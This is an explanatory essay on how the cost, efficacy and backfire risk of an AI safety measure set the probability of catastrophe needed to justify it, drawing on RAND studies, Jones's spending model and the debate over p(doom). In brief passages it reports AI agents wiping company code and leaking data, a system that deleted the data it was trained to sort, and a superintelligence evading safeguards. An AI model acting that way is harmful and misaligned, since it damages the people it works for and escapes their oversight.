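# How the cost of an AI safety measure sets the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it

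## How an intervention's cost sets the probability needed to justify it

Some people who build advanced AI believe it could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Proposals for reducing that danger range from research grants of a few million dollars to international halts on the most powerful systems, which could cost trillions in delayed or lost products, medicines and income. Analysts can compare these proposals using cost-benefit analysis, the method regulators use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They multiply the loss from a disaster by its probability, estimate how much of that expected loss a measure would remove, and compare the result with the measure's cost. They can also use the same arithmetic to find the measure's required probability, which is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which the measure is worth its cost.

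Public argument about AI risk tends to focus on the probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)". According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Other people give far lower figures. Whether a given probability is high enough to justify an intervention depends on the intervention's cost.

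The same probability of catastrophe can justify one safety measure but not another. For example, two measures might address the risk that everyone in the United States dies within ten years. One is a research programme that costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk. The other is a set of restrictions that costs $1 trillion, mostly through delayed products, and removes 10% of it. At $10 million for each of 340 million residents, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is $3.4 trillion. The research programme is then worth its cost, because it removes $34 billion of expected loss for $10 billion. The restrictions are not, because they remove $340 billion for $1 trillion. At a probability of 1% both measures are worth their cost, and at 0.01% neither is.

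### The break-even rule

If nobody takes the measure, the expected loss from a catastrophe over some period is p × L, where p is the probability of the catastrophe in that period and L is the loss in dollars if it happens.

The measure changes this in three places. It removes a fraction e of the probability, its efficacy, so that p × (1 − e) remains. It may also create some danger of its own, the backfire risk b, which comes on top. And it has a cost, C. With the measure in place, society therefore faces a total of [p × (1 − e) + b] × L + C. The measure breaks even when that total equals the expected loss without it:

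p × L = [p × (1 − e) + b] × L + C

Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves

p × e × L = C + b × L

On the left is the expected loss that the measure removes. On the right is its full price, in money and in added danger. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the required probability, written p*:

p* = (C/L + b) / e

C includes direct spending, indirect costs such as fewer competitors or later products, and forgone benefits, which are the gains in money, health or lives that the measure delays or prevents. Efficacy is the proportion of the existing danger that the measure removes, while backfire risk is the absolute amount of danger it adds, in percentage points. A measure with an efficacy of 10% reduces a danger of 5% to 4.5%, and a danger of 0.5% to 0.45%, but a backfire risk of 0.1 points adds 0.1 points in both cases. Efficacy is the hardest term to measure, and much of the evidence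 on it is expert judgement. For example, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, by the American policy research organisation RAND, surveyed 24 specialists.

The same consideration can affect both C and b. Axios notes the common worry that slowing American AI companies would give China an advantage. Lost sales and influence belong in C, but the risk that a less careful developer would then build the dangerous system first belongs in b, where it can matter much more.

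For some measures p* is above 100%, so no probability of catastrophe can justify them. This happens whenever C/L + b is larger than e. For example, a measure that removes 1% of the danger is never worth more than 1% of L, even if the catastrophe would be certain without it.

Doubt about p is less of an obstacle than it may seem. The expected benefit rises in proportion to p, so a person who cannot choose between 0.1% and 10%, and gives each an even chance, can use the average, about 5%. (This breaks down if efficacy itself depends on which figure is right, for instance because a world with a high p is also one where safety research fails.)

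### A common yardstick

Required probabilities are comparable only when they use the same loss and the same period. A simple common standard is to use a ten-year horizon, count only US residents, set the reference loss L at $3.4 quadrillion, and apply no discounting, so a dollar or a life counts the same in the tenth year as in the first.

The time horizon matters because annual chances add up. The American judge Richard Posner gives the example of the 2005 New Orleans flood in *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008). The Army Corps of Engineers had put the flood's annual probability at 0.33%, which comes to a little over 3% over ten years and almost 10% over thirty. Similarly, Hubinger's 10% in a decade is roughly 1% a year. Comparing an annual estimate with a ten-year required probability therefore produces an error of about a factor of ten.

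The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, the sum regulators use to value small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses this value for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and points out that it makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. Because L is the population times $10 million, C/L is the cost per resident divided by $10 million. The research programme costs each resident about $29, and the restrictions cost about $2,900.

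This estimate of L leaves out people in other countries, future generations and all damage other than deaths. Counting any of these would raise L and lower p*. A smaller catastrophe would lower L and raise p*. If it killed a tenth of US residents, L would be $340 trillion and the C/L term would be ten times as large. Discounting would make less difference. At 3% a year, a loss in the tenth year counts for about three-quarters of its full value, so p* for a measure paid for at the start would rise by a third at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty in e.

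### What price and backfire risk each contribute

The table gives illustrations on this yardstick. The costs, efficacies and backfire risks are assumptions chosen for round numbers.

| Measure | C | e | b | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 billion | 1% | 0 | about 0.03% |
| Restrictions | $1 trillion | 10% | 0 | about 0.3% |
| Restrictions that can backfire | $1 trillion | 10% | 0.1 points | about 1.3% |
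| Research programme that can backfire | $10 billion | 1% | 0.1 points | about 10% |

For the research programme, C/L is $10 billion divided by $3.4 quadrillion, or about three in a million. Dividing that by 1%, the share of the danger the programme removes, gives a required probability of about three in ten thousand. The restrictions cost a hundred times as much, but the probability needed to justify them is only ten times as high because they remove ten times as much of the danger. A backfire risk of one in a thousand raises that probability from 0.3% to 1.3%. The added percentage point is b/e, and it would remain even if the restrictions were free.

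In the last row, surprisingly, the cheap programme needs a likelier catastrophe than the expensive restrictions do. Both have a backfire risk of one in a thousand, but the programme has much less efficacy to offset it. For cheap measures generally, the ratio of backfire risk to efficacy (b/e) matters more than price. Adding a backfire risk of three in a million would double the research programme's required probability, as would spending a second $10 billion. Nobody can measure a risk that small for something like safety research that also speeds up the technology. Supporting a cheap measure because it costs almost nothing therefore overlooks the more important factor, b/e.

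### Comparing a measure with the next cheaper one

So far we have compared each measure only with doing nothing. A government usually has several options, and an expensive one can be better than doing nothing but worse than a cheaper alternative.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.3%, just above the threshold for the restrictions, which is 0.29% before rounding. The restrictions would then remove $1.02 trillion of expected loss for $1 trillion, a net gain of $20 billion. The research programme would remove $102 billion for $10 billion, a net gain of $92 billion. A government that can choose only one should choose the research, even though the restrictions also remove more expected loss than they cost.

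The comparison that settles such a choice is between the extra cost and the extra reduction in danger. Give the cheaper measure the subscript 1 and the costlier one the subscript 2. Moving from the cheaper to the costlier breaks even when p × (e₂ − e₁) × L = (C₂ − C₁) + (b₂ − b₁) × L. The incremental required probability is therefore

p*₁₂ = [(C₂ − C₁)/L + (b₂ − b₁)] / (e₂ − e₁)

Here the extra cost is $990 billion and the extra efficacy is nine percentage points, so the incremental required probability is about 0.32%. That is barely higher than the 0.29% required when the alternative is inaction, because the research programme removes so little of the danger. The more effective the cheaper measure is, the higher the probability needed to justify replacing it with the expensive one. If the $10 billion bought an efficacy of 8%, the restrictions would add only two percentage points for their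 extra $990 billion, and the incremental required probability would be about 1.5%, five times the figure for a comparison with inaction.

An analyst can apply the rule to a longer list by ranking the measures by cost, discarding any that costs more than another without being more effective, and comparing each remaining measure with the next cheapest. If the more expensive measure would be added to the cheaper one instead of replacing it, e₂ must be their combined efficacy. This is often less than the sum of their separate efficacies because both measures may prevent some of the same accidents.

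### Why the dollar figures are a rough guide

Regulators derive the value of a statistical life from choices about small risks, such as taking a slightly dangerous job for extra pay. Multiplying that value by a whole population applies it far outside the range of those choices. American output per head is around $86,000 a year, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), so L equals well over a century of national output. At a 10% probability of catastrophe, this method would justify spending $34 trillion, more than a year's national output, on a measure that removes a tenth of the danger. People cannot pay more than they have, and the amount they would pay per unit of risk falls as the reduction grows. The figures are reasonable for costs of up to a few hundred dollars a head, but they understate p* for costs that take a large share of income.

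Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. With these figures, the break-even rule can be solved for efficacy instead of probability. At current incomes, 4% of output is about $3,400 per person, while eliminating a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The effort therefore broke even if it prevented about 11% of the deaths, leaving aside costs that output does not capture, such as lost schooling. Jones does not claim that the country spent the right amount. In the Stanford article, he concludes that a probability of 1%, not just one of 90%, is enough to warrant economically large action.

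Ian Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes, such as nuclear and biological terrorism, pandemics and climate change, should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. For example, twelve measures that each cost 9% of national income and are each worth 10% would all pass if assessed one at a time, but together they would cost 108% of national income. This hardly matters for a $10 billion programme, but it does for measures that cost several per cent of national income, because they compete for the same money as defences against other catastrophes.

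### Posner's inverse cost-benefit analysis

Working backwards from a cost to a probability goes back to Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). *The Big One*, a long critical review by Edward Parson (2007), says the book covers four risks whose worst cases could end advanced civilisation: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner held that all four deserved more thought and effort than they were getting, and that a simple cost-benefit framework could handle them. AI also appears in the book, though not among the main four risks, and a hostile review in Mises Daily quotes Posner on "superintelligent robots" that might kill people, enslave them or put them in zoos.

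Nobody could say how likely these disasters were, so Posner divided what the government was already spending by the loss that spending was meant to prevent. This gave the probability at which the spending would make sense. The American magazine Reason reported a talk in which he did this for a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. Federal research against such an attack cost $2 billion a year, which implies an annual probability of one in 500,000. Posner asserted that the true probability was much higher, without saying how much, and on that view the government was spending too little.

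Posner's implied probability is C/L, the probability needed to justify a measure that removes all of the danger and never backfires. Real spending achieves less, so the implied probability is higher. If the $2 billion removed a tenth of the risk of a plague, the implied probability would be one in 50,000.

A true probability above the implied one justifies spending more only if the extra spending would reduce the expected loss by more than it costs. Suppose the true probability were one in 10,000 a year, so that the expected loss was $100 billion a year. Another $1 billion of research would be worthwhile only if it removed more than 1% of that loss, and it might not if the first $2 billion had already paid for the useful work. The implied probability is an average over everything the government spends, whereas a decision to spend more depends on the effect of the next dollar and should use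 the incremental required probability. Posner's division is better suited to exposing gross neglect, where the implied probability is so far below any serious estimate that even poor efficacy could not explain the difference.

### RAND's study of AI disasters

Brian Jackson and David Frelinger frame the question in nearly the same way for AI in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, a study RAND published on 6 October 2025. RAND says the study examines under what conditions efforts to prevent AI disasters, limit their damage or respond to them are worth their cost. Its subtitle covers a range from industrial accidents caused by AI to extinction events, much of it far below the reference loss. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that he and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural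 disasters to construct plausible AI disasters costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest of these, he writes, would fall well short of a national or global catastrophe.

The break-even rule also covers mitigation and response if e stands for the fraction of expected loss that a measure removes. Prevention reduces expected loss by making a disaster less likely, while a better emergency plan reduces it by limiting the damage. A plan that halves the damage from a disaster has the same expected benefit as a regulation that halves its probability. An emergency plan can do little to reduce the loss from extinction, however, since no one would be left to respond.

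The smaller the potential loss, the higher p* is. For a $10 million measure with an efficacy of 10% and no backfire risk, p* is 10% if the disaster would cost $1 billion, but about three in 100 million if it would cause the reference loss.

Jackson thinks they will be. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that complex and tightly linked systems produce some accidents however good their safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents, programs that act without waiting for instructions, into such systems, and Jackson lists agents that have already wiped a company's code, leaked sensitive data or disrupted commercial platforms. If such incidents become routine, their combined cost could greatly reduce the gains from AI, and firms or countries that manage them well could overtake rivals that adopted the technology sooner.

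A measure that guards against catastrophe can also prevent ordinary incidents. If it saves an amount S on those incidents, its net cost is C − S, and the required probability of catastrophe becomes [(C − S)/L + b] / e. If the $10 billion research programme also prevented $6 billion of routine damage over the decade, its required probability would fall from 0.03% to about 0.01%. With $10 billion of savings, it would fall to zero. These savings do not reduce b, the chance that the measure itself causes the catastrophe. If the programme's savings equalled its cost but it had a one in 100,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, the required probability would still be 0.1%.

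## How much risk policies are expected to remove: RAND's expert panel

To justify its cost, an AI safety policy has to reduce the probability of catastrophe, however high that probability is. If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone in the United States and a proposed law would leave that chance at 20%, the law has no safety benefit. A law that halves a 1% chance removes $17 trillion of expected loss if each resident's life is valued at $10 million, which is far more than a $1 trillion cost.

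Efficacy (e) is the denominator in the formula for the required probability, p* = (C/L + b) / e, so p* doubles when efficacy halves. The probability needed to justify the $1 trillion restrictions in the earlier example is about 0.3% if they remove 10% of the danger, 0.6% if they remove 5%, and 3% if they remove 1%. A tenfold error in e therefore matters as much as a tenfold error in p, but people who publish a p(doom) rarely publish an estimate of e.

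### What RAND's panel rated

In March 2026, Sasha Romanosky, Elina Treyger and Elie Alhajjar published a RAND study of legal and policy measures, one of the few in which experts answered questions about the policies themselves. It is a Delphi study, a survey in which a panel answers the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, panellists see the whole panel's answers and reasons and can change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people correct an answer if they misread the question.

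The panel consisted of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. In three rounds during January and February 2025, they considered whether 11 categories of measure would encourage behaviour that makes an AI catastrophe less likely. They judged most categories to be of uncertain desirability and feasibility, and by the end they had become more sceptical about feasibility. The two categories they found most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. They found mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising.

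The top category includes schemes that companies can start without a new law. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for reports of safety risks in its products, including risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities.

A summary of the study in ThinkTankWeekly gives average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. The summary omits the scale and counts 16 experts, where RAND counts 24. Such ratings are ordinal, so a measure rated 4 ranks above one rated 2 but need not remove twice as much risk. There is therefore no way to convert a 3.3 into a percentage and use it as e.

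The order is still informative, because a measure's overall efficacy depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a rule removes 20% of the danger from developers' mistakes and 5% of the danger from malicious users. If developers' mistakes account for 80% of the total danger and malicious users for the rest, e is 17%. If developers' mistakes account for only 20%, e is 8%, and p* is about twice as high.

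Unlike efficacy, feasibility does not affect p*, apart from the cost of campaigning. If Congress has a 10% chance of passing a law, the law's expected benefit, expected cost and backfire risk are all a tenth of what they would be if passage were certain, since a bill that fails does nothing. Evasion can raise p*, because a rule that the most careless developers ignore and the careful ones follow loses most of its efficacy but keeps most of its cost.

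This may explain part of the contrast with an earlier survey. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. For each of four areas of risk, more than 60% agreed that independent audits before a model's release would be effective, and they generally saw such measures as technically feasible. RAND's panel put mandatory audits near the bottom. The two results are compatible if audits work but American politics makes it hard to require them. RAND's ranking is therefore not good evidence that the value of e for audits is low.

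RAND's summary does not report how far the panellists disagreed. A category can be rated "uncertain" because every panellist was lukewarm or because half strongly favoured it and half strongly opposed it, and these have different implications for policy. The categories are also broad. A mandatory audit could be a two-day check of documents or six months of testing with full access to the model, so the two would need different values of e.

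### Efficacy in percentages

Another study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a Delphi process with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from 24 AI risks over five years in two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations add no AI-specific protections to what they already do. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The last column of the table shows the efficacy of these efforts, calculated here as the fall in probability divided by the probability in the first scenario.

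| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | about 43% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | about 39% |

These efficacies are far higher than the 1% and 10% in the earlier examples, but they are hard to use because nobody can put a cost on an unspecified package of mitigations. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring the experts on figures such as a share of GDP, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different packages. They also did not ask the experts which mitigations would work.

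The catastrophes are also much smaller than the reference loss. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Suppose a $1 trillion package removes 44% of the chance of a disaster that kills one million people, a loss of $10 trillion if each death is valued at $10 million. Then p* is about 23%, slightly above the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. It would be about 0.07% if the package were equally effective against the reference loss, but there is no good reason to assume that, because protections that prevent a million deaths may do little against a superintelligence that is trying to evade them.

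Experts give more usable answers when asked about named safeguards and a specific disaster. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level when they considered safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

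Bringing the annual risk fully back from 1.5% to 0.3% would be an efficacy of 80%, so the experts' implied figure is somewhat lower. At $10 million per death, an epidemic of this size costs at least $1 trillion, so removing 1.2 percentage points of annual risk is worth about $12 billion a year. A government could compare that with the price of screening. The efficacy is still a judgement, but it concerns measures that someone could price and test.

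### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

All these probabilities come from people's opinions, and some critics think such opinions should have no role in policy on extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a legitimate government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to restrict the open release of AI models, for example, must be able to explain to those who lose out why it believes the danger is large enough to justify the restriction.

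The two computer scientists see three ways to justify a probability, which are past cases, theory and subjective judgement. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no similar past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the observed frequency of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Only subjective judgement remains, and it varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, was 0.38%.

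We can't judge whose estimates of rare disasters to believe from forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Identifying the better forecaster from their scores with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Someone could therefore put every one-in-a-million danger at 1% and still have an excellent reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to join the communities that make these estimates. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

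The argument about track records is strong, and it applies to any estimate of a rare disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is weaker, because it is a claim about b that also has no reference class or tested theory behind it.

### Tokson's reply

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replies that regulators have always acted on risks they could not calculate precisely. His examples are climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, though he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He argues that a rule against acting on beliefs that reasonable people can reject would invalidate a huge number of existing laws.

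Tokson also thinks the estimates have more basis than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. An analyst can split extinction into steps, estimate the probability of each from related events, and multiply the probabilities. The analyst can base the chance that AI surpasses humans generally on the many narrow fields where it already does. Existing failures, such as a system that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted it all, bear on the chance that AI's goals conflict with ours. The species that humans and invasive animals have wiped out bear on what happens next.

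*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops a more formal version of this approach. It links each step of a scenario to about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. Experts estimate how the step's probability changes as AI passes each task, giving a best guess and a confidence interval. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it does not necessarily narrow the range of the final estimate. If a scenario has three steps and the probability of each could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, their product could range from 0.1% to 73%.

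When the numbers remain this vague, Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. I don't think this helps much with costly measures, because maximin ignores probability and would justify almost any expense to avoid extinction. Maximin also can't settle the choice when a restriction could backfire, because if extinction is possible with or without it, the worst outcomes are equally bad. Tokson acknowledges that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits of the innovation it blocks are likely to outweigh the harms. Judging that requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities.

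### Whether break-even analysis avoids the problem

Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem because it only requires judging whether p is above or below p*, and people with very different estimates can agree on that. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median AI expert's 3% comes to about 0.4% per decade, and the median superforecaster's 0.38% to about 0.05%. The $10 billion research programme in the earlier example has a required probability of 0.03%, so both would support it. Only the expert would support the $1 trillion restrictions, which require 0.3%.

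This result assumes that the research programme removes 1% of the danger. If it removes 0.1%, the required probability of catastrophe (p) rises to 0.3%, and the median superforecaster would reject the programme. Nobody has a reference class for the share of the danger removed (e) either. Break-even analysis moves some of the uncertainty from p to e, where it is easier to overlook.

An analyst who is uncertain about e can calculate p* from the average value of e, because the expected benefit is proportional to e. Suppose the restrictions are equally likely to remove 1% or 19% of the danger, whatever the true value of p. Their average efficacy is 10%, so p* is about 0.3%. Calculating p* separately for each case and averaging the results (2.9% and 0.15%) gives 1.5%, which is five times too high because p* is not proportional to e.

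A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another difficulty. The p in the formula is the probability of catastrophe without the measure, but a forecaster asked about extinction by 2100 may already be assuming that governments and companies will respond to the danger. If astronomers were certain we would deflect any large asteroid, they could put the risk of an impact at zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme because of that forecast. For AI, it is also hard to define "without the measure", because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. An analyst should therefore ask for two forecasts, one with the measure and one without, as the biosecurity study did. The difference between them is p × e − b, the absolute reduction in the probability of catastrophe, and the measure is worth its cost if this exceeds C/L. For the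 research programme, the reduction must be at least three in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies also fit this framework, as measures whose ordinary benefits justify them even if the probability of catastrophe is zero. Their rule avoids the dispute over that probability, but it also excludes a cheap measure that helps only against catastrophe, even if a probability of one in 10,000 would justify it.

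There is some evidence that experiments can reduce disagreement among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of how access to AI models affected people's laboratory skills. After forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range, and most fell slightly. These estimates were about epidemics, for which there is far more evidence than for extinction.

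Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, including Narayanan, suggest in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policymakers treat expert disagreement as a reason to produce evidence faster. Some of that evidence could concern the size of the loss. The US government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Daniel Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026). Parts of e can also be tested. A government could place disguised orders for dangerous DNA and count how many the suppliers catch, or plant flaws in a model and see whether auditors find them.

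## Public funding for AI safety research

A research grant has a known price, and it takes little away from people who use AI because it doesn't delay products or force companies out of the market. Nearly all the uncertainty about whether a $10 billion programme is worthwhile is therefore about how much danger it would remove.

### Jones's model

Jones's paper starts with the comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic and then goes further. Jones and two colleagues had earlier used a model to estimate that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them. Jones applies similar reasoning to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is roughly 5% of output a year when spread over twenty years. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, so Jones multiplies it by the share of the risk that spending would remove.

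In the model, society faces a single gamble. For a period of ten years it can spend part of its income on making AI safer, and at the end AI either kills everyone or does not. Jones takes the development of AI as given. (His earlier paper on growth and extinction risk, like work by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, asks whether to develop it at all.) Spending should rise until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

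s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk that remains. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 180, because the average American consumes $56,000 a year and the remaining life is valued at $10 million. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

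The full model replaces that guess with a curve. Some of the danger is beyond the reach of any budget, and Jones calls the rest φ, the share that money can remove. The other parameter, ξ, is the fraction of this removable part that disappears if society spends an entire year's GDP on safety. After spending n years' worth of GDP, the risk is

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ]

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending. In the baseline δ₀ is 1%, and φ and ξ are both 50%. The first year's worth of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount brings it below 0.5%. These diminishing returns limit how much is worth spending. So does limited income, because each dollar taken from consumption hurts more than the last. By the time a society gives up 15.8% of its income, another lost dollar hurts about 40% more than the first one did.

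The table shows the spending Jones finds optimal in different cases. The last three rows apply his condition for spending nothing.

| Risk with no spending | Share money can remove (φ) | Removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | Optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 50% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
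| 1% | 20% | 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 1% | 80% | 50% | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 1% | 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | 0 | 1% |

More effective research can lower the optimal budget. When ξ, the measure of effectiveness, rises from 50% to 80%, optimal spending falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller sum already removes most of the risk that spending can remove.

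Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn parameters, including a risk between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which a low risk coincided with ineffective research.

### Ten years of spending against one year of cost

These spending levels are too high. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $86,000 per person. Yet the model's recommended spending is more than a year and a half's GDP.

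The March 2025 version of the model has a units error, because it compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the consumption lost in a single year. If we count all ten years of cost and leave everything else unchanged, optimal spending falls to zero in every row of the table. The first dollar is then worth spending only when the risk is above about 2.4%, and spending 15.8% of GDP a year is optimal at a risk of 10% instead of 1%. The random simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high.

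Jones still concludes in the abstract of the later book chapter that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. The simpler willingness-to-pay argument is sound because it spreads the $100,000 over the whole period. If research could remove a tenth of a 1% risk, it would be worth up to $10,000 per person in total, or a little over 1% of GDP a year for ten years.

The same correction applies to the 1.8% from the optimal-spending condition. It is 1.8% of one year's consumption, spent once over the whole period. That is about $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for the country, which is still far more than $10 billion.

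### What the first $10 billion achieves

At a 1% risk, Jones's guess about elasticity supports a budget of $340 billion, while his curve supports no spending. The results differ because the guess and the curve imply different effects for the first dollars spent.

On the baseline curve, an extra dollar reduces the danger almost as much after the first trillion dollars as it did at the start. Since $10 billion is only about one part in 2,900 of a year's GDP, it removes about one part in 8,000 of the danger, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it is about 2.5%. With a constant elasticity of 0.01, early spending reduces the danger far more. Raising total spending from $1 billion to $10 billion removes about 2.3% of the danger, and the probability needed to justify the extra $9 billion is about 0.01%.

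Two assumptions from the same paper therefore give required probabilities that differ by a factor of about two hundred. Neither was designed for small budgets. The elasticity formula makes the risk infinite as spending approaches zero. In a young field, a few neglected projects seem likely to be much better than the average project in a trillion-dollar programme, and the curve doesn't account for this. For a government deciding on its first few billion dollars, evidence about particular projects would be more useful than either formula.

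### Lashkari's criticism

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised Jones's paper as bold and transparent but questioned most of its inputs. The slides put question marks beside the elasticity of 0.01, which implies spending about $1,000 per person, and compare this with the baseline result of 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

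A deeper objection is that Jones's model treats safety spending and AI development as separate choices. Lashkari points out that most of the measures in a 2024 list of proposals by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect development. If a safety measure delays the release of an AI system by a year, the loss is mainly the year without that system, which Jones's model doesn't include. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model to justify licensing or a moratorium. It matters less for research grants, although even these can speed up AI development.

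Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid. People could see who was dying in the pandemic, and the cost of staying at home was clear, but it is less obvious what the investment in AI safety would consist of. Climate change might be a better parallel. The United States spends an estimated 0.6–1.2% of its GDP on mitigating and preventing it. Spending 15.8% looks extravagant by comparison, but a $10 billion programme spread over ten years would cost about 0.003% of GDP a year, several hundred times less than the country spends on climate.

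The slides raise the possibility that surveys of AI researchers exaggerate the danger because of how the questions are framed and who asks them. Jones's baseline of 1% allows for some exaggeration, since the median answers in the survey he cites were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. It allows for less once all ten years of costs are counted, because the baseline then needs a risk of 2.4% to justify spending. If the 10% answer were five times too high, the risk would be 2%, and Jones's curve would no longer support any spending.

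Finally, Lashkari objects that in the model the government decides only once, whereas a real government learns over time. For research, this is a reason to start early with a modest sum. A government that spends $500 million and finds that nothing works can stop. It will have lost the money but learned something about efficacy, which is an assumption in the model.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

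In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis counting only American lives, the United States should spend much more on preventing catastrophes than it does now. Unlike many arguments for spending heavily to prevent extinction, theirs doesn't depend on the value of the generations that would never be born.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Using estimates mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century and about 1.85% over the next decade. On these figures, an average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

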